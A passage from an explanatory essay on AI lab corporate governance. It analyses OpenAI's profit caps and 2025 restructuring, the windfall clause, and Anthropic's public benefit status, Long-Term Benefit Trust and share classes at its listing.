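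If safety was the real reason, OpenAI's restraint was expensive, given how much Anthropic raised from its own listing two months later. But OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons to wait. In June the analyst Nate Elliott had called it a "precarious moment" for the company, which seemed to be losing its early lead to Google and Anthropic. He also thought OpenAI had few other sources of the capital it needed, so a long delay would be hard to sustain.

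A listing wouldn't by itself change the October 2025 terms. The Foundation would keep its Class N stock, and the company would still need its approval to create other shares with voting rights in director elections. But selling new shares would gradually dilute the Foundation's 26% stake and make it easier for other shareholders to remove directors. The Foundation's board would also see from the share price, within minutes, what each cautious decision had cost the endowment.

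## Capping investors' returns

Before the OpenAI Foundation owned 26% of the company, it was entitled to any profits above the limits on what investors and staff could receive. OpenAI set those limits to address who would get rich if it built AGI. Not For Private Gain quotes a 2020 remark in which Altman said a successful project might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe" (roughly, everything humanity could ever reach), and that one group of investors should not have it.

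### Who got paid, and when

OpenAI (2019) called its new company "capped-profit". Money was to leave it in three steps:

1. The nonprofit's board, without any directors who held a financial stake, decided whether to pay anything out.
2. Investors and employees took their shares of the payout until each reached the cap in their own contract.
3. Everything above the caps went to the nonprofit.

Each investor's returns were capped at an agreed multiple of the sum invested. The multiple was 100 for the first round, and OpenAI expected to agree lower multiples later, as the risk of failure shrank. The first backers included Khosla Ventures and the charitable foundation of Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. Microsoft was not among them, according to Fortune (2019).

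Suppose an investor put $100 million into the first round, which gives it a cap of $10 billion. If the investor's claim would otherwise be worth $40 billion, the investor keeps $10 billion and the nonprofit gets $30 billion. If the claim is worth $8 billion, the investor keeps all of it.

OpenAI negotiated a cap with each investor, according to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, a post written to correct the common assumption that the hundredfold cap applied to everyone. In 2021 Altman said the cap was in "single digits now", apparently meaning the multiple for new investors.

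Fortune reported in 2023 that once OpenAI's earliest investors had their money back, Microsoft would take 75% of profits until it recovered its $13 billion, and then 49% until it had received another $92 billion. Its total return would be capped at $105 billion, about eight times its investment. Other investors and employees would also take 49%, until they had received about $150 billion. OpenAI's nonprofit would get about 2% until Microsoft or the others reached their cap.

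### What a cap does to incentives

A cap does little to reduce everyday commercial pressure because it applies only after enormous success. When OpenAI announced its cap, TechCrunch pointed out that a $10 million investment would have to return $1 billion before the cap applied. To reach that in ten years, the investment would have to grow by about 58% a year. Until returns reach the cap, an investor gains from each extra sale just as an ordinary shareholder does, and has the same reason to complain about a delayed product.

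Investors' interests change as their claims approach the cap. Suppose the investor with the $10 billion cap now has a claim worth $9 billion. Management proposes a risky expansion that is equally likely to raise the claim's value to $18 billion or cut it to $4 billion. An ordinary shareholder would get $11 billion on average and might well agree. The capped investor would get either $10 billion or $4 billion, an average of $7 billion, and should refuse.

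The nonprofit, which controlled the company, had the opposite incentive and could gain from taking risks. Suppose OpenAI is worth $290 billion and the capped claims add up to $300 billion, so the nonprofit would get almost nothing. A gamble with equal chances of $500 billion and $50 billion lowers the company's average value to $275 billion but raises the nonprofit's average payoff to $100 billion. Shareholders of a company deep in debt face a similar temptation, since lenders bear most of the loss if a gamble fails. The nonprofit's directors had less reason to gamble than such shareholders, because they couldn't keep the money and owed a duty to the mission. With its 26% stake, the Foundation would lose on average from the same gamble, as any shareholder would.

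A fixed cap also gives investors who feel sure of reaching it a reason to want to reach it soon, which is an awkward incentive in a lab that may need to slow down. If an investor discounts future money at 10% a year, $10 billion is worth $3.9 billion today if it arrives in ten years and $1.5 billion if it arrives in twenty.

OpenAI may have partly solved this problem, but at the nonprofit's expense. According to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, The Information and The Economist reported in 2023 that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025. OpenAI had not acknowledged the change. Investors would then lose less by waiting, but the caps would soon do little to limit their returns. In ten years, a cap would grow by a factor of 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2. The first-round multiple would go from 100 to about 620, and the $10 billion cap in the example would become about $62 billion. The $40 billion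 claim would then be under the cap, and the nonprofit would get none of it. An investor who started below the cap could reach it only if the claim grew by more than 20% a year on average.

### The nonprofit's payoff before and after 2025

In the restructuring of October 2025, the nonprofit exchanged its claim on profits above the caps for ordinary shares. Let V be the total value that OpenAI eventually produces for everyone with a claim on it, and C the sum of all the capped claims. Ignoring the nonprofit's small share of earlier profits, the old rule pays it nothing until V exceeds C, and V − C after that. The new one pays 0.26V. The two are equal when

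V − C = 0.26V, so V = C/0.74

If C is $300 billion, an invented figure, they are equal at about $405 billion.

| V | Old rule | 26% stake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $200 billion | $0 | $52 billion |
| $405 billion | $105 billion | $105 billion |
| $1 trillion | $700 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The nonprofit is better off under the new rule if OpenAI does moderately well, but much worse off if OpenAI does extremely well. Under the old rule, the nonprofit's share of the total approached 100% as V grew, so no fixed percentage could have matched it at the highest values. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that Mowshowitz thought a fair exchange would have given the nonprofit more than half the company. Even a 50% stake would pay only $2.5 trillion in the last row of the table.

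The real value of C is not public. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, cites Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine's estimate of about $272 billion but considers it low. The limits in Fortune's 2023 report add up to $255 billion, so Levine's estimate is at least roughly right. With his estimate, the point of equality is $368 billion, well below the $500 billion at which investors valued OpenAI when it restructured.

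If OpenAI is worth exactly $500 billion, the nonprofit would have received $228 billion under the old rule and gets $130 billion under the new one, which is $98 billion less. But a valuation averages over very different futures. Suppose the $500 billion reflects a 10% chance that OpenAI will be worth $4.1 trillion and a 90% chance that it will be worth $100 billion. The nonprofit's old claim would pay $3.83 trillion in the first case and nothing in the second, so it is worth $383 billion on average. The 26% stake is still worth $130 billion. The gap of $253 billion is close to the low end of Mowshowitz's estimate that investors gained more than $250 billion, and plausibly more than $500 billion, at the nonprofit's expense.

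These comparisons overstate what the old rule would have paid the nonprofit, because they hold C fixed when it would have grown. If OpenAI had raised another $100 billion with a fivefold cap, C would have risen by $500 billion. The reported 20% annual increases, applied to every claim for ten years, would have raised a C of $300 billion to about $1.86 trillion. The point of equality would then be a V of $2.5 trillion, and at a V of $5 trillion the old rule would pay the nonprofit $3.1 trillion. The nonprofit would still have lost a great deal from the exchange in the best outcomes, but it would have gained over a wide range of good ones.

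The shares also have an advantage in timing. The old claim paid almost nothing until investors had received their hundreds of billions of dollars, and Obsolete puts OpenAI's projected cash burn through 2029 at $115 billion. Taylor stresses that the Foundation now has a path to major resources "before AGI arrives", which could matter a lot if the money is meant to help society prepare.

So far the Foundation has spent little of it. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report on the nonprofit's tax filing for 2025, which the newspaper obtained. The nonprofit began the year with about $14 million on hand and ended it with holdings worth $167 billion, more than any other American charity. It gave away about $41 million. Grants have since increased. *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, reports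 that the Foundation approved $1 billion in commitments over the eight months to December 2026 and has paid out several hundred million.

### Dilution and the warrant

The Foundation's 26% stake shrinks as OpenAI issues new shares. If the company, worth $500 billion, sells another $100 billion of stock, the stake drops to 21.7%. That is still worth $130 billion, because the company is now worth $600 billion, but the Foundation gets a smaller share of any later growth. If the company's value reaches $5 trillion, the stake will be worth $1.08 trillion instead of $1.3 trillion. This comparison assumes the company could have reached that value without the new money.

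The Foundation's warrant gives it more shares the higher the share price goes, but only if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. It therefore restores part of the Foundation's old claim in the cases where the Foundation gave up the most. The warrant doesn't dilute other shareholders unless the price rises that far.

The warrant requires a tenfold rise in the share price, which is harder to reach than a tenfold rise in the company's value. If OpenAI increases its number of shares by 30%, the company will have to be worth about $6.5 trillion, not $5 trillion, before the warrant pays anything.

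When OpenAI restructured, it did not publish how many shares the Foundation could receive under the warrant. *Obsolete* cites a report in The Information that the shares could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars if OpenAI were valued at $5 trillion. The report relied on one person involved in the talks. Even an extra $500 billion would raise the Foundation's total in the table's last row to only $1.8 trillion, compared with $4.7 trillion under the old rule.

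The tax filing gives a better idea of what the warrant is worth now. It divides the $167 billion into $140.2 billion of equity and $26.8 billion of rights to OpenAI shares. 凤凰网 describes the holdings as equity and warrants, so those rights are probably the warrant. If so, the warrant adds about a fifth to the value of the Foundation's shares and makes up for roughly a tenth of the loss that Mowshowitz estimates. This value is an average over possible outcomes, and the warrant will most likely expire worthless but could be worth far more.

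### Why OpenAI dropped the caps

In a May 2025 letter quoted in *Obsolete*, Altman gave his main reason for dropping the cap. The capped structure had made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, he wrote, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies." Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that access to more capital would help OpenAI make acquisitions and do "other normal things companies would do."

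The need for money was the more urgent reason. Fortune (2024) reported that by December 2024, OpenAI's unusual structure was hindering its fundraising. Some investors had made their funding conditional on a change, and Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout* suggests this was because the old structure made OpenAI's stock harder to sell or less valuable. Individual caps also complicate a stock-market listing, where every share of a class has to be the same. A share that stops paying after a limit set by someone else's contract would be very hard to price.

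*Obsolete* found Altman's argument about competition unconvincing. If no company will earn the trillions that OpenAI once imagined, the caps will never apply, and investors have no reason to care about removing them. Investors did care, which suggests they thought OpenAI might reach the caps. This is a good objection, but it doesn't show that Altman was wrong about competition. Rivals could make profits that large less likely, but still likely enough to affect what an investor will pay.

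The evidence on fundraising is mixed. Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* notes that OpenAI's claim to have lost investors over its governance contradicts an earlier Bloomberg report that its October 2024 round was oversubscribed. The article also quotes SoftBank, a Japanese investor that had put in $30 billion with a right to take back $10 billion if the restructuring stalled. After OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control, SoftBank's finance chief said "nothing has really changed." SoftBank seems to have cared more about getting ordinary shares than about who appointed the board.

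Mowshowitz disputes the fundraising argument. He accepts that new investors might insist on uncapped shares, but argues that OpenAI could have sold them such shares and kept the caps on money it had already received. Earlier investors had agreed to their caps, and lifting the caps on their existing investments brought in no new capital. He also worries that a nonprofit that gives up its financial rights may find it easier to give up its control rights later.

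OpenAI's defenders can reply that a smaller share of a better-funded company may be worth more. The increase in value needed for the nonprofit to break even depends on how well OpenAI would have done with the caps in place. If C is $300 billion and OpenAI would have been worth $500 billion, the nonprofit would have received $200 billion under the old rule. To match that, the restructuring has to raise the company's value to $769 billion, an increase of 54%. That is possible if OpenAI would otherwise have run short of chips. If OpenAI would have been worth $5 trillion anyway, the restructuring has to raise its value to $18 trillion or, equivalently, make the $5 trillion outcome 3.6 times as likely. The reply is therefore strongest for modest success and very weak for the outcome the caps were designed for.

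Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* reports that in April 2026 OpenAI negotiated a cap on the revenue it must share with Microsoft under a separate agreement, and that the cap could save it $97 billion through 2030. The savings benefit all of OpenAI's shareholders, including Microsoft, and the Foundation gains only in proportion to its stake.

### The windfall clause

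A lab could commit to donating part of any very large profits without capping investors' returns. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposed that AI companies sign a binding agreement to donate a large share of any profits so great that only a transformative breakthrough could produce them. It set the threshold relative to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, so that it would rise with the economy.

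The payments would work like income tax brackets, with a higher rate on each further slice of profit. Here is an illustrative schedule for a world that produces $120 trillion a year:

| Slice of annual profit | As a share of world output | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to $120 billion | Below 0.1% | 0% |
| $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 1% to 10% | 20% |
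| Above $12 trillion | Above 10% | 50% |

A company with $200 billion in profit would owe 1% of $80 billion, or $800 million. A company with $3 trillion in profit would owe $10.8 billion on the second slice and $360 billion on the third, a total of about 12% of its profit.

This is far less strict than OpenAI's original caps, which may have let investors and staff take about $272 billion over the company's life. Under the schedule above, a company could earn nearly half that every year and owe nothing. But a clause has practical advantages. It applies to the company, so all the company's shares stay identical and can be listed on a stock exchange. Shareholders always keep at least half of each extra dollar, so they don't lose interest in growth at some arbitrary point. A lab can also sign a clause without having a nonprofit parent.

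O'Keefe and his co-authors thought labs might agree because the promise costs little when a windfall is remote, while the goodwill of staff, governments and the public is useful immediately. Companies that don't know which of them will win also have some reason to insure against losing. They argued that American corporate law would probably allow the promise, much as it allows ordinary corporate giving.

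No major AI lab is publicly known to have signed a windfall clause. Signing would have reduced a company's value least when hardly anyone expected a windfall, and that time has largely passed. Investors now pay hundreds of billions of dollars for AI companies partly because the companies might be extremely successful, so a clause would lower the share price. A lab that signed alone would raise money on worse terms than its rivals. Signers would also have to agree on who receives the money, and stop companies from shrinking their reported profit by paying staff more or by moving their best models to an affiliate that hasn't signed.

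OpenAI's caps were binding contracts too, and Altman had described them to Congress as such. They ended because the parties agreed to replace them, and the nonprofit that was owed any returns above the caps shared nearly all its directors with the company that would have paid them. A windfall clause would be just as easy to undo unless the recipient were independent of the lab and had good reasons to refuse changes.

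## Benefit corporation and trust: Anthropic

Anthropic never capped its investors' returns. Its founders relied on the benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors accept lower profits for the sake of the mission, and on a trust that chooses most of those directors and has no financial stake in their decisions. The company kept both arrangements when it listed its shares in November 2026, and added a special share that gives the founders a majority of the ordinary votes.

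### What Delaware law asks of directors

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. State law requires its directors to balance profit, the public benefit and the interests of people the company affects, but doesn't specify how much weight to give each. Directors meet this requirement if they inform themselves, have no conflict of interest and reach a decision that some person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve.

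Suppose Redwing, a hypothetical AI lab, is a Delaware public benefit corporation whose tests suggest a small chance that its new model would help someone build a weapon. Fixing this would take three months and cost $400 million in sales. The board has done its duty if it studies the tests and delays the release. It has probably also done its duty if it studies them and releases the model anyway because hospitals are waiting for it and a rival's model is no safer. A shareholder who sued over either decision would probably lose. The law therefore protects directors who want to show restraint, but it requires restraint only in extreme cases, such as when a board never discussed the danger.

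Only shareholders can bring such a case. Under the statute, directors owe no duty to anyone else based on that person's interest in the public benefit, so someone harmed by Claude would have to rely on other laws, such as product liability. The shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed on a stock exchange, either 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

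The listing therefore made Anthropic's directors much easier to sue. Investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*), which made a 2% stake worth about $19 billion. At the offer price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares, which plenty of pension funds and charities can afford. They would still have to meet the usual conditions for suing on a company's behalf, such as having owned shares when the board made the disputed decision. Directors who got the balance wrong would seldom have to pay damages, because Delaware law doesn't treat that mistake by itself as bad faith unless the directors had a conflict of interest or the charter is stricter. A shareholder could realistically hope for a court order at most.

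The statute also requires a report to shareholders on the public benefit at least every two years. Anthropic has promised to produce one every year and makes it public. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) measures progress towards five aims, from solving the technical problems of AI safety to sharing AI's benefits, and ends with a commentary by the trust. Because Anthropic chose the aims and assesses itself against them, the trust's commentary is the closest thing to an outside opinion in the report.

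Since 2020, a Delaware company has been able to drop its PBC status with the board's approval and a simple majority of shareholders' votes, unless its charter sets a higher threshold. How long Anthropic stays a PBC, and how its directors use their discretion in the meantime, depends mostly on who elects them.

### What the trustees can and can't do

Anthropic announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) in 2023. Anthropic wanted its directors to have the accountability and incentives to balance profit against the public benefit "at key junctures", when their decisions would matter far beyond the company. Lawyers who helped design the trust called it a "modest experiment" in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance.

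Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, after giving notice to a committee of Anthropic's board. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, takes these rules from the final prospectus, which authorises five trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew indefinitely. They own no Anthropic shares, and neither the founders nor the investors vote on their selection.

The trustees' main power is to elect and remove the directors who make up a majority of the board. They also advise the company's leaders on major decisions. But Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the October prospectus expressly denies them authority over strategy or day-to-day management. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, but Anthropic's trustees have to persuade the directors to halt one, or replace them and hope the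 new directors agree.

The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, examined the charter in force in early October 2026 and found that Anthropic must give the trust advance notice of certain actions, including transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. A Wall Street Journal report, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), said the trust could block important decisions, but this probably refers to the notice requirement. Notice gives the trustees time to act, but the directors would do the blocking.

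Few people can legally enforce the trustees' duties. The beneficiaries of an ordinary trust, such as the children of someone who has died, can sue a careless trustee, but Anthropic's trust serves a purpose and has no such beneficiaries. Its designers gave the right to enforce it to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough equity for long enough. State attorneys general can sue the OpenAI Foundation's directors on the public's behalf, but Anthropic's trust has no such regular supervisor. If the trustees neglected humanity's interests to please investors, the people who could sue them would mainly be those who had benefited.

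### A majority that lasted five weeks

The trust's power over the board was to grow in steps. According to early descriptions, it would elect a majority by 2027, and in May 2024 TIME reported that it would be able to fill three of the five seats by that November. The trust used its rights slowly. It chose the software executive Jay Kreps in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. At the end of 2025, it had chosen two of the five directors.

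In February 2026 Anthropic changed its charter so that the trust could elect four of the seven directors. Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, joined the board that month, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined on 14 April. Anthropic then announced that the trust's appointees made up a majority of the board.

Critics had trouble checking how many directors the trust had chosen. Kingston, a business ethics professor, noticed that Anthropic had described Kreps and Hastings as the trust's choices when it announced their appointments, but had not done so for Liddell. He wondered whether the company was counting Daniela Amodei, its president, as the fourth. The charter examined by loops suggests that the fourth was Liddell, because ordinary shareholders filled the seats of both Amodeis.

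The trust's majority on the board lasted 38 days. Kreps resigned on 22 May, presumably because of a conflict of interest, loops suggests, and the trust had still not replaced him on 7 October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders, and the charter let the chief executive break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest in the matter. So for more than four months the trust left the deciding vote on most questions with the executive it was meant to oversee, although it could have filled the seat itself. Good directors take time to recruit, especially just before a huge listing. But the trust took nearly three years to reach a majority and then let it lapse within weeks, which suggests that the trustees didn't regard having the votes as urgent.

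### Who sits on the board and the trust

In early October 2026 the board looked like this:

| Director | Background | Who filled the seat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive and co-founder | Ordinary shareholders |
| Daniela Amodei | President and co-founder; chairs the board | Ordinary shareholders |
| Yasmin Razavi | Partner at Spark Capital, an early investor | Holders of preferred stock |
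| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | The trust |
| Chris Liddell | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors | The trust |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of Novartis | The trust |
| Vacant | | The trust |

Since the listing, a general shareholder vote decides the three board seats that ordinary and preferred shareholders used to fill, and the trust elects the other four directors. According to Zinner's diagram of the final prospectus, one of the trust's four seats requires additional approval. The trust can therefore fill only three of the seven seats on its own, which is less than a majority, so its control of the board depends partly on whoever gives that approval.

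The trust has four members. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs it and is the only one of the five original trustees still serving. Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July 2026, and the Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October.

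The fifth seat has been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. There is no evidence that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee. But trustees who think the company might hire them have a reason to stay on good terms with its management, even if they own no shares. Requiring former trustees to wait before joining the company would reduce that problem.

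Critics also ask whether the trustees know enough about AI. The original five included the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, now on the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND. Both left within about a year. Kingston thinks the trust now covers foreign policy and economic disruption fairly well, but the danger of losing control of AI much less well. He notes, though, that Bernanke endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues for halting the development of superintelligence. Mowshowitz similarly considers the LTBT a good governance body, but not an AI safety body.

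Trustees can dismiss a director who lied without understanding how a model works. It is harder to recognise an unreasonable risk when management defends it with persuasive technical arguments, and that situation is closer to the emergency the trust was designed for. Trustees without technical expertise have to rely on someone else's judgment, and the most readily available experts work for Anthropic.

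### The listing and its five classes of stock

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, and they began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November (Anthropic, 2026). A day before setting the price, the company had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78. It then increased the offering to 980 million shares, nearly 24 million of them from existing shareholders.

Five classes of stock divide up the votes and the profits:

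| Class | Holder | Vote | Share of profits? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, founders, other investors | One vote per share, 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
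| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | No |

The single Class F share almost completely separates votes from ownership. Each co-founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg, so the seven together own roughly a tenth of the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* cites a report that Dario Amodei's stake, then about 2%, was among the smallest held by any founder-CEO taking a company public in recent decades. The co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and Lichtenberg calculates that they could give away 98% and still have a say over the controlling vote.

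Issuing more stock doesn't dilute the founders' 50.1% voting share. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, their votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, which could let public shareholders influence that decision. Unlike Class T, the founders' share expires after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven in the founders' company.

The founders hold more than half of the general vote, so Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some requirements, including the rule that most directors be independent. Anthropic warned investors that Class A holders generally can't affect the outcome of any vote.

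Zinner reports that Amazon owned 14.6% of the stock after the offering and Google 13.4%, before the underwriters' extra shares slightly diluted both stakes. Both companies hold only Class N shares. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, also bought $26 billion of Class N shares in a private sale alongside the listing. If these companies sell their shares to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares generally become Class A and gain a vote, but that vote comes out of the same 49.9% that the other shares divide.

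Suppliers have some power without votes because Anthropic needs their chips and financing. The final prospectus lists about $900 billion in contractual commitments, compared with the roughly $800 billion that Mowshowitz found in October, and $70.7 billion is due within a year. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie some of its funding to revenue targets. If Anthropic held back a model for safety and missed such a target, it could lose access to that money just as its sales were falling. Zinner cautions that having these rights doesn't mean any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. The listing raised about $117 billion after expenses, which made Anthropic less dependent on its suppliers, at least for now.

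Anthropic put another 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund. The shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price. The fund will give money to charities and perhaps to people harmed by AI, such as workers who lose their jobs to it. It is separate from the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), so Anthropic's trustees, unlike the OpenAI Foundation's directors, have no endowment to protect.

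According to Rijo, employees other than the co-founders receive Class E shares, which they lose if they join a competitor. In its October filing, Anthropic planned to create this class when the offering closed. In its November amendment, it moved the creation to just before the closing, so the employees' voting class would exist before the public's shares did. The Class E votes matter little in everyday business but could decide whether the trust survives.

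### Who wins three disputes

Suppose the trust and the founders disagree, all seven board seats are filled, and the trust's directors side with it.

| Decision | Who must agree | Likely winner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replace the chief executive | A majority of the board | The trust |
| Sell the company | The board and a majority of general votes | Whichever side opposes the sale |
| End the trust against its wishes | The founders and the employees | The founders, if the employees join them |

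If the trustees lost confidence in Amodei, they would first try to persuade the four directors they elect to dismiss him. Those directors owe legal duties to Anthropic and don't have to follow the trust's instructions, but the trustees could remove and replace any who refused. Once all four agreed, the directors could dismiss Amodei by four votes to three. The founders' 50.1% wouldn't help him, because it elects only the other three directors. Adding seats wouldn't help either, because the trust is entitled to a majority of the board, whatever its size.

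If one of the trust's seats were empty, Amodei would keep his job. The vote would be three to three, and a motion to dismiss him fails without a majority, even though his conflict of interest would bar him from breaking the tie. The trustees would have to fill the seat before they could dismiss him, and if it were the one that needs someone else's approval, they might not fill it in time.

Under Delaware law, selling the company through a merger normally requires the approval of the board and then of a majority of the outstanding votes. The trust's directors can block a sale in the board vote. The founders can block it in the shareholder vote even if every Class A shareholder wants it, because Class A shareholders hold only 49.9% of the votes. If the founders and the trust's directors both favour a sale, public shareholders can't prevent it.

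A hostile bidder that bought every Class A share would still have only 49.9% of the general vote and could not elect any director against the founders' wishes. This blocks the takeover route to amoral drift that Hart and Zingales described. PBC law also probably lets directors accept a lower bid from a more careful buyer, whereas directors of an ordinary Delaware company who decide to sell it for cash must try to get the best price.

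### How the trust can end

Accounts of the override differ partly because the rules changed. In 2023, the lawyers who designed the trust described three ways to amend it. One allowed a supermajority of stockholders to change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise over time, as people gained experience with the arrangement and the technology became more powerful.

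Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2026) puts the early threshold, in force until November 2025, at 75% of voting power. Meeting it was one of two routes, and the other required majorities of the founders' stock and the preferred stock. The count excluded non-voting preferred stock and the trust's own shares. Later reports put the threshold at 85%, which fits the designers' description of a rising threshold.

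But loops found no provision in the October 2026 charter that would let shareholders override the trust. The charter allowed Class T stock to become ordinary stock, but only with the consent of the trust and a supermajority of several other classes. These findings are compatible because the charter protected the trust's stock, while the means of ending the trust itself had to be in the trust agreement, which was still secret.

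The listing changed who can overrule the LTBT. Mowshowitz concludes from the October prospectus that the founders "with the employees" can do so. This matches Popular AI's description of Class E, which votes on specified protections. Public shareholders can't overrule the LTBT without the founders, who also can't do it alone.

The 85% figure is a poor guide to the company today, because it dates from when Anthropic was private and the founders did not yet have their special share. Had Anthropic applied that figure to the new general vote, the founders would have needed about 70% of the Class A votes as well as their own. Under the new arrangement, they need the support of their own employees. How hard that is to get depends heavily on the majority required. A popular chief executive who was about to lose his job might win a simple majority, but a requirement of nine in ten would let a fairly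 small group of dissenters save the trust.

The trust also has to use its powers before the founders and employees can organise. If the trustees dismissed a chief executive, the override might come the following week, and a new board could then reappoint him.

### Three years of secrecy

The trust agreement became public on 26 October 2026, when Anthropic filed it and the founders' agreement as exhibits to its registration statement. Until then, outsiders had to rely on Anthropic's summary, the article by its lawyers and what they could infer from the charter.

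Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the safety practices of AI companies, made the main complaint in 2024 in *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. He argued that Anthropic had never shown publicly that the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked. Stockholders could amend the trust by a supermajority, but outsiders didn't know how large a supermajority was required or whether a few big investors could reach it. In October 2026, loops was still asking for the trust agreement and for a separate voting agreement that might bind the trust to elect particular directors. By then executives were meeting potential investors, and Bilanz reported four days before the filing that the trust's terms remained undisclosed.

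Private companies seldom publish agreements like this, and Anthropic had no legal duty to do so. But it had presented the trust to the public as a reason for confidence when only insiders could check how strong it was. Securities law eventually required Anthropic to disclose the terms, which critics had requested without success. Buyers in the offering had about three weeks to study them before Anthropic set the price.

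### Whether the exit is a strength or a weakness

Anthropic and OpenAI both pair a PBC with a separate body that guards the mission, but as of June, a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate that body. A paper discussed in Fortune (2026) argues that this power makes Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's, because investors with a last resort are more willing to put up money and have less reason to attack the trust by other means, such as lawsuits or pressure on individual directors.

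Apart from protecting investors, the override could also guard against mistakes by the trustees, who choose their own successors and answer to no voters. Four people could become complacent, fall under someone's influence or dismiss a good chief executive because of a rumour, and without an override nobody could easily correct the mistake. A very high threshold would prevent its use in ordinary disagreements but still allow a remedy when almost everyone else thought the trust had made a serious mistake.

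The listing weakens the first of these arguments, because investors no longer have decisive power, but it strengthens the trust against them. Amazon and Google together own about 28% of Anthropic, but even with the support of every public shareholder they can't remove the trustees, elect a majority of the board or sell the company. If amoral drift comes from outside shareholders, Anthropic is now about as well protected against it as a listed company can be.

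The trust is less protected against Anthropic's own leaders and staff. It might be needed most when the founders have persuaded themselves that they must race and most employees agree, which is exactly when the override is available. Class E shares carry no claim on profits, but many employees also own ordinary stock, and a long delay to an important model could cost them a lot. Trustees who expected to lose an override vote might never challenge the company. The trust could then look independent for years without its independence being tested.

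Defenders can reply that no legal document would save the trust in that situation. A lab depends on a few thousand people whom its competitors would gladly hire. If the founders and nearly all the staff opposed the trustees, a trust that nobody could override might win the vote but be left with almost no employees, as OpenAI's board nearly was in 2023. An override at least settles the dispute by a known procedure. The founders would also have to campaign for it among employees, many of whom joined because of the mission, and they could hardly do that without the public finding out.

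## What happens when mission guardians overrule investors

Investors want a way to remove trustees because trustees can do damage. Jesse Fried of Harvard Law School and his colleague Idan Reiter make the fullest case for taking that danger seriously in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026). They argue that people whom investors can't remove may hurt a company's owners and set back its mission at the same time, using Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI as examples.

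### Guardians who answer to nobody

A mission guardian can put the mission above investors' wishes, and investors don't choose who fills the role. Fried and Reiter focus only on guardians who pick their own successors and serve a mission that conflicts sharply with profit, in a company that has outside investors. They call these guardians "agents without principals." Society can't replace a guardian who serves it badly, the way shareholders can replace an ordinary director.

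Most critics expect guardians to do too little. Nobody can measure how much a lab has benefited humanity, so nobody can reward a guardian for it, while founders, staff and suppliers all press for growth. Fried and Reiter accept this but think guardians may also do too much. Guardians who have no clear measure of success and answer to nobody can take a stand that is expensive and fails. Harm to investors alone wouldn't prove that the arrangement had failed, since guardians exist to give up profit when the mission requires it. Fried and Reiter call it "double trouble" when guardians endanger or harm investors and also bring about the opposite of what they wanted.

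They know of only three companies with such guardians: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Other well-known companies with a mission lack one of the ingredients:

| Company | Who controls it | Why Fried and Reiter exclude it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mozilla | A nonprofit foundation that owns all of it | No outside investors |
| Patagonia | A trust with all the votes; a nonprofit owns the rest | No outside investors |
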